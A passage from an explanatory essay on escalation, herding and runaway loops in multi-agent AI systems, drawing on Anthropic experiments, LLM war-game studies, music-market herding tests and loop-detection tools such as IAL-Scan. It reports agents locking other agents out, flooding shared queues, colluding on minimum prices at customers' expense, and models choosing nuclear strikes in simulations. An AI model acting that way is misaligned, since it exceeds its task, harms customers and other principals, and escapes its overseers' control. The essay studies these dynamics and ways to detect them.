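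The conflict may be less artificial than the access the agents were given. Anthropic based the design on behaviour it had seen in real use, although it gives no details of the case. Two managers could easily give agents contradictory instructions about the same codebase without knowing it. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents push so hard to finish their tasks that even subtle mistakes lead to conflict, including in settings meant to be cooperative.

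### Similar agents competing for a shared resource

Agents can also escalate when they want the same thing and there isn't enough of it. Suppose ten agents share a queue that accepts a fixed number of jobs and picks requests at random. If each agent sends one request a second, each gets 10% of the places. An agent that increases its rate to 30 a second gets 77%, so the others have a reason to do the same. Once they all do, each gets 10% again, but the queue receives 300 requests a second instead of 10.

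Anthropic saw a similar flood of requests when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they quickly set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests, or about one in every 20,500.

It's unclear whether the agents raised their rates in response to each other or simply all chose a high rate. The second explanation is plausible because copies of a model often make the same choice. In an early version of another experiment, agents running the same model all started building a game at once, and 18 out of 30 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop", although they could have chosen almost any name.

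Shared habits can also make a group stop cooperating all at once. Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others but everyone does badly if they all do. Although the agents could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time.

Anderson describes two ways copies of a model could start misbehaving together. The behaviour could spread from one agent to another, or something in a shared environment could trigger each of them separately. If the agents react separately, isolating the first one to misbehave would not protect the rest. Varying the agents might help more. Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly than those in its experiments because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

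Similarity can also prevent escalation. In Anthropic's pricing experiments, three to eight agents with identical costs sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. They avoided both a price war and the runaway prices of the two Amazon booksellers, but at the expense of their customers.

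### War games between language models

When agents in a simulated crisis use nuclear weapons, they may have provoked each other, or they may have been inclined to go that far anyway. In the model above, the first explanation corresponds to high responsiveness and the second to a high baseline. War-game studies offer some evidence about both, but none separates them cleanly.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) simulated eight countries over 14 days, with the same language model running all eight. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. They tested five models that are now several generations old.

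Even in a neutral scenario with no initial attack, the average escalation scores were positive after the first day. The countries chose that day's actions before seeing what the others would do, so feedback between them can't explain the scores. The cause could be the models' own tendencies or the instructions, which gave some countries conflicting aims.

The evidence for feedback on later days is mixed. GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 in the neutral scenario, but most of the increases across models and scenarios were too small to rule out chance. Some runs jumped by more than 50% in a single day. Military capacity also rose steadily with every model, which Rivera and colleagues call arms-race dynamics. However, each decision to arm added a fixed amount, so capacity would have risen the same way if countries had armed at a constant rate and ignored their rivals.

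The agents' written reasoning gives some support to the idea of an arms race. In one run, GPT-3.5 justified a full nuclear attack by citing a rival's new nuclear weapons. But GPT-4-Base, a model without safety training, once reasoned that it should use nuclear weapons because it had them. About 7% of its actions were nuclear, compared with 0.2% or less for the four other models in nearly every scenario. Since all the models played the same game, a gap this large is strong evidence that a model's own tendencies affect escalation.

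In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied newer models in longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crisis games totaling 329 turns, mostly against each other. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the intention. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was accidental.

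Claude used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its already extreme choices. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender.

Feedback clearly played some part, since threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. But restraint didn't reliably calm an opponent. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and usually did what it announced, and Payne found that its opponents learned they could safely escalate against it. It lost all four of these games against other models. This doesn't fit the simple model in which a milder action always draws a milder response, because the opponents were pursuing victory as well as reacting to threats.

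GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In one game, it built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th. Its opponent, Gemini, had just predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay below the nuclear threshold. The approaching deadline, rather than a new provocation, seems to have prompted the attack. Deadlines varied by scenario, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the story.

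*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) replaced the live opponent with nine rounds of escalation written in advance. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of this ten-round game. The rival couldn't retaliate, and a nuclear attack guaranteed victory. Touchent varied how well the country was already doing and the language of the prompt, with 30 runs for each combination.

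Five of the nine models launched in most runs under every condition. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of runs in each, even when its side was certain to win without an attack. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and 0% in Japanese.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With the same English prompt and its side already winning, the model launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The rival's behaviour was identical in both cases, so the difference can't have come from feedback.

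These results show that a model can recommend a nuclear attack without a live opponent provoking it, but not how often it would do so without earlier escalation. The written history already contained nine rounds of escalation, which the models may have been reacting to. Touchent would need to vary the rival's aggression to find out. The prompt also didn't mention civilians and told the models that their leaders expected them to win, so they may have recommended an attack partly to follow instructions. GPT-5.2's restraint in Payne's games without deadlines suggests that it has no fixed preference for nuclear war.

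Anthropic's experiment provides clearer evidence that feedback was necessary, because the agents began with an ordinary programming task and weren't thinking about rivals until their work conflicted. But the models' own tendencies strongly affected what happened next. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often kept fighting until time ran out, while Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, sometimes after locking the others out.

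## Why identical runs end differently

Anthropic repeated its three-way conflict 120 times with each model, and the same instructions sometimes led to a lockout and sometimes to a truce. Groups that start out almost identical can end up behaving very differently. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example with 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of people who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, one has 1, and so on up to 99.

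- The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone.
- One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins.
- Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and the riot keeps growing until it includes all 100.

Suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The first rioter still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so no one joins in.

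The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming "a crowd of radicals" for the first event and "a demented troublemaker" for the second. Reporters in both cases infer motives from the outcome, although 99 of the 100 people are the same. Observers could easily make the same mistake with software agents. If 100 agents all approve a plan, most of them may only be following the others, and if 99 stay quiet, one small change may still be enough to make them all act.

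Granovetter also gives the general rule. Let F(r) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than r. If r(t) is the share rioting at step t, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, that happens only when everyone has joined. In the altered crowd, it happens at 1%.

Thresholds spaced this evenly are unrealistic, but the outcome can be just as sensitive when thresholds follow a bell curve. Granovetter kept a crowd's average threshold at 25 and varied the standard deviation. As the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to six. Just beyond that point, the number jumped to nearly 100.

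Chance can also decide who is in the crowd. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0% to 99%, and 100 of them gather at random. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0%, so nobody riots. There is another 14% chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0% and nobody has a threshold of 1%, so only that person riots. About half of all crowds therefore end with at most one rioter, and two cities with identical populations could have very different histories.

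### When individual mistakes help

Granovetter's people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, gave them some randomness instead. If L% of the group is active, a person with a threshold of T% acts with probability

1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))),

where a smaller m means more randomness. At m = 0.2, people deviate from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. Someone with a threshold of 25% would act alone with a probability of about 0.7% per step.

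At Granovetter's critical spread of 12.2, adding noise to the thresholds made the crowd's behavior easier to predict. With exact thresholds, nearly everyone joined in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest failed. With noisy thresholds, the crowds converged on full participation within about 25 steps, because somebody eventually acted early and bridged each gap in the thresholds.

The benefit depends on group size. In groups of ten, the standard deviation of the outcome fell only from 27 to 21 percentage points. Several of the LLM experiments described earlier used three to six agents, which is probably too few for mistakes to cancel out. Randomness can also make outcomes less predictable in groups with so few instigators that they would reliably stay quiet if thresholds were exact. With noisy thresholds, a few people in these groups sometimes start a cascade by mistake.

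### Parallel worlds with the same songs

We normally see only one outcome, so nobody can tell whether a hit song would have succeeded again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by creating several histories. Their Music Lab experiments let 14,341 people listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others, split among eight separate "worlds", also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

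The worlds produced different hits. The best songs, judged by their popularity among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success became more unequal and less predictable in a second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity.

In October 2026, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues at Cornell and Stanford reported a version with LLM agents in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They generated 48 songs with the music program Suno and tested 13 models on the titles and lyrics. Every agent received a persona with an age, gender, country and favourite genres. It picked four titles, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. Each recommendation raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

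Each model had 17 worlds:

- **Independent:** 1,440 agents saw no counts.
- **Weak influence:** in each of eight worlds, 720 agents saw the counts, with the titles in random order.
- **Strong influence:** in each of another eight worlds, 720 agents saw the counts, with the most recommended titles first.

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. The agents never exchanged messages, so they could influence each other only through the counts and the order of the list.

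Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. Divergence is how far the recommendations in an influence world depart from those in the independent world. If pᵢ is song i's share of recommendations in the influence world and qᵢ its share in the independent world, the divergence is

D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ),

summed over all 48 songs. It is zero if the shares are identical. A song that rises from 2% to 20% adds 0.46, while one that falls from 20% to 2% subtracts only 0.05. The researchers added half a recommendation to every song's count before calculating D, since a song with no independent recommendations would otherwise make it infinite.

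Unpredictability is how much the influence worlds differ from each other. For each song, it is the average gap in market share between two worlds,

uᵢ = (1/28) Σ |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|,

where the sum covers all 28 pairs of the eight worlds j and k. The overall figure, U, is the average of uᵢ across the songs.

Under strong influence, U averaged 0.0239 across the models, so the typical gap between two worlds was larger than the average song's entire market share (1/48, or 0.0208). The typical gap between random halves of the independent world was 0.0028. The agents' separate judgments were therefore very stable as a group, and nearly all the unpredictability came from letting them see the counts.

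The 13 models' divergence averaged about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The eight models that didn't reason before answering diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as humans. All 13 models were more unpredictable than humans under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than humans under strong influence.

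### The first 30 agents

Hashemi and colleagues also checked how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of the other 690. They compared this with how well the song's popularity in the independent world predicted its popularity under influence. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction. These are the figures for strong influence:

| Population | Prediction from independent popularity | Prediction from the first 30 |
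|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Average reasoning model | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average non-reasoning model | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

Early and late agents might simply share the same taste, so a high number in the last column doesn't prove herding by itself. But 30 agents can make at most 120 recommendations, which is a very rough sample of taste, while the independent world had 1,440 agents. If taste explained everything, the independent world should predict the later agents' ranking better than the early agents do. It did worse for every model under strong influence and for every model except GPT-5 under weak influence. With Gemma 3 4B, the later agents almost exactly reproduced whatever ranking the first few happened to create.

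Among humans, the first 30 were a better predictor than independent popularity only under strong influence. Under weak influence, their correlation was 0.316, compared with 0.740 for independent popularity.

### Whether the group corrects itself

A cascade can start badly and still recover if later participants judge for themselves. To check for this, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into earlier and later halves and compared each half with the independent ranking. Human choices moved closer to that ranking in 15 of the 16 influence worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among the LLM populations, some worlds improved and others got worse, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

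Human self-correction has limits too. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) inverted the popularity counts in a music market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, although the most appealing songs eventually recovered.

Hashemi and colleagues say they can't rule out that the LLM worlds would also have corrected themselves if the runs had continued past 720 agents.

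The comparison with humans needs more caution than the comparison among models. The human participants heard real songs by unknown bands, chose how many to sample and downloaded the ones they liked. The agents read generated lyrics, had to sample exactly four songs and made recommendations. Under weak influence, the humans saw a grid and the agents saw a list. Any of these differences could affect how much people or agents rely on the counts, and only a human experiment with the same materials could show whether they do.

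The order of the list also complicates the strong-influence comparison. Even when the order was random, humans strongly favoured songs near the top, while most models barely did. Some of the humans' apparent herding may therefore have been reluctance to read a long list, in which case the true gap between humans and models is wider than measured. But if displaying counts makes models pay more attention to the top of a list, the true gap could be narrower than measured. Hashemi and colleagues suggest listing the least popular songs first to separate the effect of popularity from that of list position.

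### Running a copy with one action changed

Parallel worlds show how differently complete runs can end, but they vary in thousands of random ways. To trace the effect of one action, an experimenter can copy a simulation, change that action in the copy, let both continue with the same random numbers, and count the agents whose behaviour differs at each step.

The original and the copy need to use the same random numbers so that any difference between them can be traced to the altered action. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of choosing "yes" in the original and 63% in the copy. If each version draws its own random number, the choices will differ about 47% of the time, mostly by luck. If both use the same number from 0 to 100, the choices will differ only when it falls between 60 and 63, which happens 3% of the time.

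*Self-Organization to the Edge of Ergodicity Breaking in a Complex Adaptive System* (Lesmana, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 256 learning agents. Each agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Some pairs of agents earn more when they match and others when they differ, so no arrangement suits every pair. The agents learn from past rewards, and a temperature setting controls how random their choices are.

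At a temperature of 0.1, the difference between the copies soon disappeared. At 1.0, it spread to a substantial part of the group. Lesmana and colleagues estimated the branching ratio from the number of newly affected agents at each step. The ratio rose from 0.70 at the lowest temperature they tried to 1.28 at the highest, and crossed 1 at a temperature of about 0.30, close to the value predicted from the spectral radius.

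In the full model, each agent has its own temperature, and after every step a newcomer with a random temperature replaces the agent with the worst results. From most starting points, this pushed the group to a ratio of about 0.95 without anyone tuning it. A group that started with very low temperatures stayed at about 0.85. This matters for prediction because some systems may drift towards the threshold as they adapt, even if their designers started them well away from it.

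At low temperatures, changing a single action had no lasting effect, but separate runs could settle into different states and stay there, depending on their earlier paths. At high temperatures, one change could alter many agents' later actions, yet separate runs had nearly the same long-run distribution of average rewards. An experimenter who wants to predict the final state therefore needs fresh runs as well as copies of a run with one action changed.

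### Small changes in a committee of language models

The altered-copy test is harder to run on LLM agents because the unaltered copy has to behave identically, which commercial services don't always allow. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) points to rounding as one reason. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. If two candidate words are nearly tied, this difference can change which one the model chooses.

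Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, avoided the problem by running five copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own system. The copies discussed three health-insurance policies for 20 rounds, always outputting the highest-scoring token. All 16 unaltered reruns that went to the end of the discussion matched exactly.

In a follow-up test, nudging the model's internal activity while it chose a single token changed the text within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) when the two best candidates were nearly tied. The text never changed in the 2,560 trials where one candidate had a clear lead.

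Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. The wording stayed different in all 15, but a preference or decision changed in only four, and the final decision in three. Because they selected cases where the text had already changed, three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often changing a token changes the decision. The result shows that changing one token can reverse a committee's decision, but that many changes in wording don't affect it.

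A more practical test is to rephrase the question. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) gave similar committees 20 versions of each of 12 policy scenarios, differing only in wording or formatting. The committees often reached different recommendations. These changes usually mattered less when the agents each judged once without discussion, so the discussion seems to have amplified existing differences.

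Repeated runs of commercial systems with the same wording drifted apart even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. For a healthcare scenario, Shimao and colleagues estimated how fast the gap between runs grew. With a committee of five copies of one model and no assigned roles, the rate was 0.0221 per round, which would widen the gap by about half over 17 rounds. With a mixture of models, the rate was 0.0947, which would make the gap five times as wide over the same period. More diversity didn't always make the gap grow faster. Adding roles raised the rate for the single-model committee but lowered it to 0.0519 for the mixed one.

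Giving agents a shorter memory of earlier arguments slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. This is good evidence that feedback through the conversation caused part of the divergence.

### Learners that never settle

Two agents can behave irregularly without any randomness at all. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who learn while playing rock-paper-scissors against each other. Each player gradually makes more use of moves that do better than average against the opponent's current mixture. For the first player, the rule is

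dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay],

where xᵢ is how often the player chooses move i, y is the opponent's mixture and A is the table of payoffs. The term (Ay)ᵢ is the average payoff from move i, and x·Ay is the average payoff from the player's whole mixture. The second player follows the same kind of rule, so each is learning about an opponent who keeps changing in response.

If ties are worth nothing, the players' mixtures of rock, paper and scissors follow regular patterns. Sato and colleagues then made each tie worth a small gain to one player and an equal loss to the other. When that amount was 0.25, whether learning was chaotic or regular depended on the starting mixture. If the first player started by choosing rock half the time, learning was chaotic when that player's starting share of paper was 1%, 2% or 3%, but regular when it was 4% or 5%.

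In the chaotic cases, small differences grow exponentially. The fastest growth rate that Sato and colleagues report is about 0.062 per unit of time, so a small gap between two starting points doubles roughly every 11 units. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of the starting measurement would extend an accurate forecast by only about 37 units.

The players' average payoffs are still predictable. Over a long run, they equal the payoffs at the game's equilibrium, where each player chooses each move at random a third of the time, though they fluctuate more along the way.

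This model treats learning as smooth and continuous, so it doesn't establish that LLM agents learn chaotically. But it does show that unpredictable behaviour doesn't require complicated agents, large groups or chance. It also shows why knowing two agents' rules may not be enough to forecast their actions.

### What can still be forecast

The range of outcomes is often predictable even when the next outcome isn't. Someone who had watched many of Granovetter's random crowds could correctly predict that about half would produce at most one rioter. In Music Lab, the best songs rarely ended up at the bottom. Lesmana and colleagues found that cascade sizes followed a stable pattern across 25 runs, with small cascades common and very large ones rare.

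Researchers can also estimate whether a system is near its threshold. In Lesmana and colleagues' model, the altered-copy test identified the temperature at which changes began to spread. A branching ratio near 1 is another warning, partly because chain sizes vary so much there. Researchers cannot tell from either measurement which action will start the next large cascade.

Knowing the probability of a large cascade gives little help in predicting when one will start. Suppose each event independently has a 1% chance of starting one. The average wait is 100 events, but there is about a 10% chance that a large cascade starts within the first ten, and a 37% chance that none starts in the first 100. Because the events are independent, a long quiet period doesn't change the risk at the next event.

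The winning option is hardest to predict before any agent has acted. In the song experiment, much of the uncertainty was gone after 30 of the 720 agents had acted. An observer could therefore forecast the rest of a run fairly well from its beginning, but by then it might be too late to get a result based on the agents' own judgments.

### Whether more runs or better agents would help

More runs give a better estimate of the range of outcomes. With only eight worlds, an outcome with a 10% chance of occurring in each would be absent from all of them 43% of the time. But even a thousand runs wouldn't show which song will win the next one. Repeated runs may be most useful for showing that a winner is arbitrary, which a single run can't do.

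More information about the agents can remove some uncertainty. An observer who knew every threshold in one of Granovetter's crowds could predict the outcome with certainty. But Salganik and colleagues argue that knowing more about the songs or participants in their music market would not make success fully predictable, because similar groups produced different hits from the same songs.

Reducing the randomness of individual agents didn't help much either. When Hashemi and colleagues lowered the temperature of the non-reasoning models from 1.0 to 0.7, average divergence rose slightly, from 1.62 to 1.75. Letting agents of all 13 models read 12 songs instead of four reduced average divergence from 1.19 to 0.75, though unpredictability fell less, from 0.0239 to 0.0201. Hiding the counts removed nearly all of the unpredictability, but it also prevents agents from learning anything useful from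 each other.

The evidence that more capable agents diverge less is stronger. Across the 13 models, divergence correlated negatively with scores on a general intelligence index, at −0.851 under strong influence and −0.551 under weak influence. The second correlation narrowly missed statistical significance. For unpredictability relative to each model's own baseline, the correlations were −0.733 and −0.719, respectively. The reasoning models also scored higher on average, so the data can't separate the effect of general capability from that of reasoning before answering.

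These correlations suggest that newer models will herd less on simple tasks like this one. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored highest of the 13, was far from immune. Under weak influence, its first 30 agents predicted later popularity with a correlation of 0.947, compared with 0.741 for independent popularity. Hashemi and colleagues found that models that herded less did not reliably correct themselves, and they warn that agents may be more susceptible on harder tasks or when they can argue with and reward each other.

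In competitive settings, better agents could make behaviour harder to forecast. A rock-paper-scissors player can exploit any regular pattern it notices in an opponent's moves, so capable players have a reason to avoid patterns. Sato and colleagues conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic. An observer couldn't predict the next move in either case, since players in equilibrium would choose their moves at random.

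## Finding loops before and during a run

The behavior of Sato and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players can be impossible to forecast, even for someone who knows both learning rules exactly. It is often easier to tell whether a set of rules can form a loop at all, and a team can sometimes do this before running the simulation.

### Searching the triggering graph

Suppose a company's agents follow four rules:

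1. When a customer complains, open a ticket.
2. When a ticket opens, save a summary in a shared folder.
3. When a file appears in the folder, check it and open a ticket if it contains an error.
4. When a ticket opens, email the customer.

To look for a cycle in a set of rules, one can repeatedly delete any rule that triggers none of the remaining rules, or that none of them triggers, until no more can be deleted. For example, suppose rule 1 can trigger rules 2 and 4, rule 2 can trigger rule 3, and rule 3 can trigger rules 2 and 4. Rule 4 is deleted because it triggers nothing, and rule 1 because nothing triggers it. Rules 2 and 3 stay because each triggers the other. Any rules that remain always include a cycle, because each can trigger at least one remaining rule, and a path from rule to rule through a finite set must eventually return to one it has already visited.

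If no rules are left, the graph is acyclic and no chain can pass through the same rule twice. With 20 rules, a chain can be at most 20 actions long. The whole reaction must therefore end, as long as each action triggers only a finite number of others, but it can still be large. If ten rules form a line and each action triggers three actions by the next rule, a reaction that starts with one action by the first rule contains 29,524 actions.

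A cycle shows only that a loop is possible. Rule 3 opens a ticket only when it finds an error, so the loop never runs if the summaries never contain errors.

In *Behavior of Database Production Rules*, Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein (1992) used a triggering graph to analyse rules in Starburst, an IBM database system. In *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, Baralis and Widom (1994) criticise this method for comparing rules only shallowly, which can produce arrows in the graph between rules that never trigger each other. Their own method works out how one rule's action would change the result of another rule's condition.

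Two of their example rules for a bank show why this helps. One sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500. The other raises any rate between 1% and 2% to 2%. Both rules read and change the interest rate, so a shallow comparison would draw arrows in both directions and report a cycle. But a rate of 0% isn't between 1% and 2%, so the first rule can't trigger the second, which removes that arrow and the cycle with it.

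Some real cycles can run only a few times. Lee and Ling detect these by writing out the conditions for successive trips round a cycle and checking whether they can all hold at once. Their earlier rule inserts (Y, 0) after any (X, Y) with X equal to 1. A third action would require 0 to equal 1, so the cycle must end. The basic method ignores conditions on data that the rules change, because such a condition might be false on one trip and true on the next.

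Another way to prove that a cycle ends is to find a whole number that falls each time around and can't go below zero. Debray and Hickey mention a company that cuts budgets in response to a revenue shortfall. If each round of cuts reduces a shortfall of $50,000 by at least $1,000, there can be at most 50 rounds.

These methods need precise conditions, which LLM agents rarely have. An agent might respond to a message with any action it has permission to take, so a cautious analyst has to draw an arrow from the message to each of those actions. If five agents share a channel and each can answer the others, the graph has 20 arrows between agents and many cycles. The graph is correct, but it doesn't help the analyst decide which cycles to worry about.

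### Why no method settles every case

Better analysis can remove many false cycles but can't remove all doubt, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem).

Suppose a checker could always predict correctly whether a program will stop. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite, running forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stopping if the checker predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. The same limit applies to any system of rules that can imitate every program.

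*Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) describes how to set up a game of Magic that carries out the steps of any chosen Turing machine. The first player is guaranteed to win if the machine halts, and can't win otherwise. The construction works with tournament-legal decks and uses no chance or hidden information.

Every move by both players is forced, yet no general method can determine who will win. A judge asked whether the forced moves would ever end would face the same problem, and couldn't rely on waiting for a position to repeat, because a machine can run forever without returning to an earlier state. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) extends the result to another card game.

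These proofs apply only to methods that must answer correctly in every case. A checker that sometimes answers "unknown" is still possible, and individual loops can still be easy to recognize, such as A and B answering each other forever.

The proofs also depend on unlimited memory. If a system has N possible states and always moves from a given state to the same next one, it must stop or repeat a state within N steps. Once it repeats a state, it loops forever. A checker can therefore find out whether the system stops or loops by running it for N steps. In practice, N may be too large for this. A system with 100 on-off switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and visiting them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

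A hard limit makes it much easier to tell whether a loop will end. If a program ends every run after 50 model calls, an analyst doesn't have to predict what the model will do. They only have to check that the limit applies to every path around the loop.

### Checking agent code for missing limits

*When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a tool released in July 2026 that does this kind of check. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The tool reads an agent's Python code without running it.

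IAL-Scan first translates the code into a common representation. Developers usually build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that handle tasks such as calling models and running tools. The setting for a limit is named "max_turns" in one framework and "recursion_limit" in another. Some steps don't appear as ordinary calls in the developer's code because the framework makes them. IAL-Scan covers eight frameworks and records the same facts for each, including where the program calls a model or tool, what determines whether it continues, which data grow and where there are exits or limits.

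IAL-Scan then builds a dependence graph, which is similar to a triggering graph but more detailed. It includes arrows created by the framework, such as one agent handing work to another. The tool searches this graph for groups of nodes in which every node has a path to every other. The search ignores exits and limits because they affect when a loop ends, not whether the path closes. The tool keeps a cycle only if the program can reach it in normal use and the cycle involves agent actions, expensive calls or growing data.

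For each remaining cycle, IAL-Scan checks whether an effective limit covers the whole path. A loop in the open-source project Bisheng failed this check. The code keeps calling a model as long as the model's output includes tool calls, so that output determines whether the loop ends. When the output includes a web search request, the code adds the request and a matching tool message to the conversation and sends the longer conversation back to the model. The code contains a "break" command, but it only exits a smaller loop inside the main one.

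A numerical limit can also apply to the wrong loop. Suppose a writing agent can make ten model calls per draft, and a reviewing agent can reject any number of drafts. Each draft stays within its limit, but 1,000 rejected drafts could use 10,000 calls. The reviewer's loop would need a limit too.

IAL-Scan found 340 candidate loops in 264 of the 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 then examined extracts of the code and removed likely false alarms, leaving 74 findings. Two researchers independently reviewed these, and the team confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms were real loops with limits the tool had missed, such as a framework's default maximum of three iterations.

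Retries without a limit accounted for 17 of the confirmed findings, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations among several agents for 14.

Precision doesn't measure how many loops IAL-Scan missed. To look for missed loops, the researchers ran a coding agent and a simpler LLM-based check on the 264 projects with candidates. They reviewed 239 additional places that these methods flagged and found seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. They didn't run this comparison on the other 6,285 projects, so the 47 affected projects are a minimum. Even within the 264, the search was incomplete because the coding agent timed out or failed in 75.

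"Confirmed" here means only that the reviewers read the code and found a loop without an effective limit. They didn't establish how often it would run out of control in practice.

The results also depend on the model that filters the candidates. In three runs with GPT-5.5, the initial list of 340 candidates was the same, but the final list included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, it included only 41. A team that can review more false alarms might do better without this filter.

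IAL-Scan deliberately excludes loops that are useless only because of what the agents write. Two agents could spend 200 permitted turns rephrasing the same idea without being flagged, because their conversation has a limit. The tool also filters out ordinary repetition, such as reading a long list of search results page by page.

The tool also analyses each project separately, so it wouldn't find a loop between a purchasing agent in one company's code and a supplier's agent in another's. It couldn't find a loop that an agent creates after it starts running either, such as the two background scripts that Ash wrote. Finding those requires monitoring the run.

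### Recognising a repeated state

The most direct way to find a loop during a run is to check whether the system has returned to an earlier state. Storing every state in full would take a lot of memory, so a monitor can store a hash of each one instead. A hash is a short number calculated from a larger piece of data, and identical data always produce the same hash. After each tick, the monitor calculates the state's hash and checks whether it matches an earlier one.

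Different states can have the same hash, but this is rare if the hashes are long enough. With a million states and well-mixed 64-bit hashes, the chance of any accidental match is about 1 in 37 million, and the hashes take up only eight megabytes.

In a closed simulation with fixed rules and no randomness, a true match between two states proves that the loop will continue forever. If agents make random choices or receive outside information, a match shows only that they have returned to the same state once.

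The monitor also needs the right definition of a state. If A and B number their messages and the hash includes the number, no state ever repeats and the monitor misses the loop. If the hash leaves the number out, the monitor finds the loop after two ticks. But in the version where the agents count down from ten and stop at zero, leaving out the number would produce a false alarm, because the number determines when the exchange ends.

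Floyd's cycle search needs even less memory. It runs two copies of the same simulation, one at twice the speed of the other, and compares their states. Suppose one simulated editor adds 20 words to any paragraph of 100 words or fewer, and another cuts 60 words from any longer paragraph. The length of a 10-word paragraph would then go from 10 to 30, 50, 70, 90, 110, 50, 70, 90 and so on.

| Round | Slow copy | Fast copy |
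|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 90 | 90 |

The copies match in round 4, which proves there is a loop. The method always works because, once both copies are in the cycle, the fast one gains one position per round and must eventually land on the slow one. To measure the cycle, the monitor can pause one copy at 90 and advance the other until it returns to 90. It passes through 110, 50 and 70, so the cycle has four steps.

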